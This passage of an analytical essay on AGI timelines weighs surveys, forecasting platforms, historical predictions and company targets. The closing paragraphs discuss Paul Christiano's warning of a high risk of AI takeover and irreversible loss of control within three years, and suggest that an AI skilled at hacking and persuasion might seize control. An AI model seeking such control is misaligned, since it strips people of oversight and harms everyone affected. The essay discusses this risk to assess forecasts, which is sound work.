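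A proof checker only accepts or rejects a finished proof. It gives no hint that the answer to a question about points on a page lies in another part of mathematics. This weakens an objection Deutsch could make, that a proof checker is a fixed test and that chess programs also meet fixed tests. His objection would be stronger in physics, where an explanation has to fit the world as well as be consistent. Defector mentions an OpenAI researcher who used 400 million tokens (words or parts of words) trying to get a realistic quantum theory of gravity, and failed. Physicists have been failing at this for about a century, so we learn little about machines from one more failure, but a success would have been much better evidence against Deutsch than any theorem.

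### Has AGI already arrived?

Chen and colleagues concluded in February 2026, before any of these proofs, that "we have artificial systems that are generally intelligent" (quoted in Daily Nous, *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*). They assume that people have general intelligence and point out that it comes in degrees. They also complain that sceptics keep predicting failure just beyond whatever machines have most recently achieved.

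A letter in reply said that the comparison was unfair because the concept of intelligence comes from human beings, whose minds nobody fully understands, whereas engineers designed language models and know that they work by predicting the next token. But engineers mainly know how they trained the model. That doesn't tell them what the model can do, just as knowing about natural selection doesn't tell us that people can do algebra. And people would still be intelligent if neuroscientists worked out exactly how brains think.

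Most of the disagreement is about what standard a system must meet to count as AGI, so both sides can accept every result and still disagree about the name. If AGI has to cover the full range of people's intellectual work, a system that fails most of the projects in the Remote Labor Index does not qualify. Chen and colleagues use a standard closer to the abilities of a single person. By that standard, the same score counts much less against the system, because hardly any freelancer could produce professional work in animation, architecture and data analysis, let alone prove a famous conjecture as well.

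None of these results settles whether such a system is conscious. A chatbot trained on billions of pages of human writing will describe feelings convincingly because people do, so its descriptions would probably sound the same whether or not it was conscious.

Success at one kind of work also doesn't guarantee success at another. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* suggests that models might solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. A computer can check a proof automatically, so a program can practise on millions of them and learn from every mistake. A wedding takes months to plan, and the guests may disagree about how it went. This would make wedding planning slower to learn, not impossible, but a proof of the Riemann hypothesis is weak evidence that a model can do it. The rise in scores on the Remote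 Labor Index is better evidence about messy work, although the average can rise a long way while scores on some kinds of project stay at zero.

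## Why possibility does not settle the date

Someone can be certain that people could build AGI and still expect it to take three centuries. The chance of AGI by a given year *T* is the product of two numbers:

P(AGI by *T*) = P(feasible) × P(success by *T* if feasible).

The probability of AGI by 2035 is the probability that AGI is practically feasible, multiplied by the probability that it will be built by then if it is feasible. The possibility argument supports only the first number. Suppose Anna is certain that AGI is feasible but thinks a feasible project has only a 10 per cent chance of success by 2035. She should put the chance of AGI by 2035 at 10 per cent. Ben thinks there is only a 60 per cent chance that AGI is feasible, but gives a feasible project a 90 per cent chance of success by then. He should put the chance of AGI by 2035 at 54 per cent, although he is less sure than Anna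 that AGI is feasible.

Failure so far also tells us something about feasibility, though it may be very little. Suppose we start with a 0.9 chance that AGI is feasible, and think that a feasible project had an 80 per cent chance of still failing by now. Out of 1,000 possible histories, AGI is feasible in 900, and in 720 of those nobody has built it yet. Nobody has built it in the other 100 either. So 820 histories contain no AGI so far, and it is feasible in 720 of them:

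0.72 ÷ (0.72 + 0.10) ≈ 0.88.

Decades of failure have lowered the chance that a thinking machine is feasible from 0.9 to 0.88. They would have lowered it to about 0.47 if a feasible project had only a 10 per cent chance of not having succeeded by now. The size of the drop therefore depends on how likely a feasible project was to have succeeded by now.

### Forecasts that have come due

Turing's 1950 forecast for 2000 was partly about hardware, and he got that part right. He expected computers to store about a billion binary digits within fifty years, which is 125 megabytes, roughly the working memory of a good home computer in 2000. He underestimated how long the programming would take, and GPT-4.5 passed his five-minute test 25 years late. He also expected people in 2000 to speak of machines thinking without being contradicted, but Chen and colleagues were still contradicted in 2026.

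Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. By 1985 companies were selling "expert systems", which applied hand-written rules to narrow jobs such as choosing the parts for a customer's computer, but nothing on sale came close to doing all the work a person can do.

The failure to build a thinking machine by 1985 is only weak evidence that it can't be done. The fastest computer that year, the Cray-2, did about two billion operations a second, 500,000 times fewer than Carlsmith's central estimate for matching a brain. If that estimate is even roughly right, the project would almost certainly have failed by then even if it was feasible. Simon had also predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov forty years after that prediction,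 so Simon was right that a machine could do it but wrong about the date by thirty years.

Pessimists have a mixed record too. In a 2012 essay, Deutsch wrote that AGI research had made no progress in six decades, and that nobody was any better at programming an AGI than Turing would have been. That autumn, a neural network called AlexNet won the annual ImageNet image-recognition contest. Given five guesses per photograph, it failed to name the object about 15 per cent of the time, compared with 26 per cent for the runner-up. Today's language models grew out of the same line of work.

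Deutsch could reply that none of this counts. The summary of his Cambridge talk (Deutsch and Siskin, in *Knowledge Creation and its Risks*) includes the claims that progress in AI is not progress in AGI, and that AGI is inevitable but shows no sign of being imminent. But he also thinks a single missing idea might be enough. Somebody could have that idea next week, so it is hard to see what sign he would expect.

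Chalmers's emulation argument concludes that there will be AI "before long", which he stipulates to mean within centuries. Someone could accept every premise and have no idea whether to expect AI in 2030 or 2230. Chalmers knew that this timescale was cautious compared with other predictions. The mathematician I. J. Good had predicted an ultraintelligent machine by 2000, Yudkowsky had predicted in 1996 that there would be runaway growth in machine intelligence by 2021, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil expected human-level AI by 2030. Chalmers wrote in 2010 that he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, but thought it more likely than not before 2100. Good's and Yudkowsky's deadlines have passed without the predicted event. Kurzweil's and Chalmers's are still open, though human-level AI by 2040 now looks a good deal more likely than it did in 2010.

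### Other things people knew were possible

People knew from birds that flight was possible thousands of years before anyone built an aeroplane. On 9 October 1903, the *New York Times* suggested that a working flying machine might take between one and ten million years. The Wright brothers flew ten weeks later. Wilbur Wright later admitted that even he had told his brother in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years.

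Physicists in 1933 knew that atomic nuclei held enormous energy, but not how to release it on a useful scale. That September Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the nucleus, said that anyone who expected to get power from transforming atoms was talking moonshine. He was right that firing particles at nuclei used far more energy than it released. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist living in London, was annoyed when he read the report, and he soon thought of a way around the problem. If a neutron could split an atom that then gave off two more neutrons, the reaction would keep itself going.

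Szilard patented the idea but did not know which element would work. He tried several, and none worked. At the end of 1938 Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Berlin found that neutrons split uranium, and four years later Enrico Fermi's team, which included Szilard, ran the first nuclear reactor in Chicago. The reactor came nine years after the moonshine remark, and for more than half of that time the people involved did not know that neutrons could split uranium.

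The Sun runs on fusion, and physicists understood the basic reactions by the end of the 1930s. In 1955 the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha predicted that someone would find a way to control fusion within two decades. In 2022 an American laboratory finally got more energy out of a fusion experiment (3.15 megajoules) than its lasers had delivered to the fuel (2.05 megajoules). But the lasers had drawn about 300 megajoules from the grid, and there is still no fusion power station. Most of what remained in 1955 was engineering, so knowing that "only engineering" remains is little reason to expect a machine soon.

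Some possible machines never get built because people decide against them. Starting in 1958, American physicists worked on Project Orion, a spaceship propelled by a series of small nuclear explosions. A model using chemical explosives flew. The test ban treaty of 1963 outlawed nuclear explosions in the atmosphere and in space, and the project ended two years later. Chalmers would call this a defeater. He points out that nothing internal to AI rules out defeaters, which is another reason feasibility does not give a date.

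People can easily choose among these cases to suit an argument, and optimists about AGI tend to cite Rutherford while pessimists cite fusion. People remember Rutherford's remark because it was wrong, but they rarely collect sceptical remarks that turned out to be right. Lists of famous inventions have the same problem, because they leave out unfinished technologies and so make the typical wait look shorter than it is.

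A fairer test uses a list drawn up in advance. In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener named a hundred innovations they thought very likely by 2000. Richard Albright reported in 2002 that expert judges considered fewer than half of these forecasts good and on time, but about 80 per cent of those in computing and communications. That is mildly encouraging for AGI if AGI is more like a faster computer than a cure for cancer, though much of the disagreement is about which it resembles.

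### What researchers and philosophers expect

The newest large survey of AI researchers is AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The group collected the answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. AI Impacts invited people who had published at six leading AI venues in 2023, according to Portfolio's Hungarian news report *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). About 10 per cent replied.

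The combined forecast gave a 50 per cent chance that by 2042 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. On a separate question, about when machines would be able to take over every *occupation*, the combined forecast reached 50 per cent in 2098.

This result is strange, because an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so a machine that could do every task should be able to do every job. The previous survey had the same gap, with 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues say they do not know the cause, but they mention two differences between the questions. Only the question about tasks included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. And before the question about all occupations, people had to consider particular workers, such as truck drivers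 and surgeons, and name a job that would be among the last to be automated. I suspect the second difference matters a lot, because it is easier to imagine machines doing "every task" than a robot replacing one's own plumber.

A small change of wording can move the date. In the 2023 survey, half the respondents gave the chance of success by certain years, and the other half gave the years by which the chance would reach 10, 50 and 90 per cent. These are logically the same question, but when asked about tasks, the first group put a 50 per cent chance 34 years away and the second put it 17 years away. A single year such as 2042 therefore sounds far more precise than it is. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends giving a range instead. For the 2023 answers about tasks and occupations together, the range runs from a 20 per cent chance by 2048 to an 80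 per cent chance by 2103.

The changes between surveys are more informative than any one date. Researchers surveyed in 2016 gave machines a 50% chance of being able to do all tasks by 2061. That date was 2060 in the 2022 survey, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 at the end of 2024. The expected wait shrank from 45 years to 18 in eight years. Progress evidently surprised many researchers, and the latest answers are two years old. The sample probably includes too few people from the leading AI companies, who publish less than they used to.

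In a much smaller and more recent survey, the news site Cybernews questioned 103 AI researchers in October 2026. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that only four of them (3.9 per cent) considered AGI unachievable. About 22 per cent thought it already existed, 24 per cent expected it within two years and 19 per cent in three to five, yet 52 per cent said that reaching it would take a fundamental discovery. At least 18 per cent must therefore have thought both that a discovery was necessary and that AGI was already here or no more than five years off. With only 103 people, none of the percentages is reliable to within a few points, but they are consistent with researchers nearly all accepting that AGI is feasible while disagreeing about when it will come.

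Philosophers have mostly addressed whether machines could have minds, rather than when they will. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, about 39 per cent accepted or leaned towards the view that some future AI systems will be conscious, and 3 per cent took that view of the systems that existed then. The question gave no date and was not about intelligence. Philosophers know the arguments about whether machines could have minds as well as anybody, but their training does not help them predict how fast engineers will work.

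### Forecasters who keep score

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) comes close to separating the probability that AGI will ever exist from its likely date. In April and May 2026, the institute asked a panel of experts how likely it was that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed, and when this would happen if it did. To count as AGI, a system had to outperform 90 per cent of professionals on at least 90 per cent of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of a person.

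The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance of agreement before 2100. If it happened, the median year was 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039 and a 75 per cent chance by 2065. Multiplying gives the overall chances, at least roughly:

- by 2039, 0.8 × 0.25 = 20 per cent;
- by 2050, 0.8 × 0.5 = 40 per cent;
- by 2065, 0.8 × 0.75 = 60 per cent.

On these figures, it is more likely than not that the panel will not have agreed by 2050, so a headline saying that experts expect AGI by then would be misleading. "Superforecasters", people with exceptional records at predicting world events, gave the same 80 per cent and a median year of 2047.

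Agreement that AGI exists is also not quite the same as AGI existing. In an earlier survey by the institute, the average expert predicted that 23 per cent of the panel would say in 2030 that AI had followed a "rapid" scenario. According to *Introducing LEAP*, the institute first reported this as a probability and corrected it after critics objected. The two can differ, because if every expert were certain that the vote would split 23 to 77, they would put the chance of most of the panel choosing "rapid" at zero.

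Forecasts on public platforms give earlier dates. TechBullion's *AGI Predictions Have Compressed from 2060 to 2033 in Six Years* (2026) reports that in early 2026 the combined forecast of nearly 2,000 people on Metaculus was a 25 per cent chance of AGI by 2029 and a 50 per cent chance by 2033. In 2020 the site's median forecast had put AGI about fifty years away. Traders on Kalshi, a betting market, gave OpenAI a 40 per cent chance of achieving AGI by 2030. Each platform defines AGI differently, and Metaculus's best-known question on AGI requires the system to assemble a model car.

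Platforms and panels have an advantage over Simon because they also make short-range forecasts that people can check. Lately these forecasts have mostly underestimated how fast AI would progress. One panel's median expert predicted that the best score on a set of hard programming problems would be 14 per cent in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* notes that GPT-5.2 scored 33 per cent soon after the survey closed, although the problems change over time. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that in 2025 a quarter of experts put the chance of AI solving a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040 at only 30 per cent. Alpöge and Claude's computer-checked proof of one of those problems, the Riemann hypothesis, appeared in November 2026.

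Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with eighteen months of AI progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it most, and AI experts somewhat less. The leaders of AI companies were a little too optimistic. Todd's rule of thumb is that what they promised in six months took six to eighteen months.

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an unsigned website, seems to contradict this, since only one of its five settled predictions came true. But the site collects the most attention-grabbing predictions and counts near misses as misses. In March 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that AI would be writing 90 per cent of code within six months. The site correctly marks this as wrong. At his own company, though, AI's share of approved code had passed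 80 per cent by May 2026, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), and *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) reports more than 90 per cent by November. Reaching 90 per cent therefore took between fourteen and twenty months instead of six, and only at one company unusually keen on AI.

A good short-range record is only weak evidence that longer forecasts are accurate. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that a group of forecasters was about right on benchmark scores in 2025. Their median forecast for when machines would be better than people at every cognitive task was 2030. That is harder to predict than next year's benchmark scores, because it requires knowing how much machines still have to improve and whether the last few tasks are much harder than the rest. The group was also not a random sample. Epoch AI's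 *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes them as mostly junior AI professionals of a kind common among people who worry about AI safety.

### Targets and warnings

People inside the AI companies expect much faster progress than people outside. In *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) found that 91 per cent of Anthropic's staff expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39 per cent of American adults. More than half of the staff thought AI would be able to do at least 80 per cent of their current work by then, while 5 per cent of American workers thought this about their own jobs. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* and found academics more sceptical of explosive growth than company staff.

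The staff see the newest systems first, so their opinion deserves some weight. But they also chose to work at an AI company, probably in part because they already expected AI to matter enormously, and many of them will be rich if they are right. It is hard to say how much these biases should reduce the weight we give their opinion, but Todd's scores suggest the reduction should be smaller than most outsiders would have guessed in 2024.

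In October 2025 OpenAI set a goal of having an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In September 2026 it said it had reached an earlier goal, an automated "research intern", and repeated the 2028 goal. The 2028 date is a target, not a forecast. Companies often miss targets, and OpenAI gains from sounding ambitious. But OpenAI can put enormous resources into meeting the target, so it is more informative than a prediction by someone with no control over the outcome.

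Some evidence suggests that the target is not absurd. Anthropic reports that the share of its research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 per cent to 26 per cent between March and August 2026. People hand over the easy work first, so there is no good reason to expect the share to keep rising in a straight line, which would take it to 100 per cent in November 2027. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, which gives Anthropic's figures, also reports that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced people can finish in hours or days.

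An automated researcher might bring AGI much closer by speeding up AI research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) quotes Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who in May 2026 gave a 60 per cent chance that an AI able to build its own successor without help would exist by the end of 2028. It also reports that in August 2025 experts and superforecasters gave only an 8 to 20 per cent chance that the growth of effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) would triple by 2029. Both forecasts could be right, since an AI might be able to build its successor, but not much faster than people do.

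Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI on human feedback, said at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026 that he thought there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. Two months earlier, Chivers (2026) quoted him in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* as seeing a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term.

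Christiano knows how these systems learn as well as almost anyone, so his warning is good evidence that the idea of a takeover soon should be taken seriously, but it does little to support a particular date. He gave no number in that sentence, and people reasonably call a 20 per cent risk "high" when the outcome is this bad. The absence of a takeover by November 2029 would not by itself show that he was wrong. The warning is also not quite about AGI, because an AI that was very good at hacking and persuasion might take control while still unable to do many ordinary jobs.
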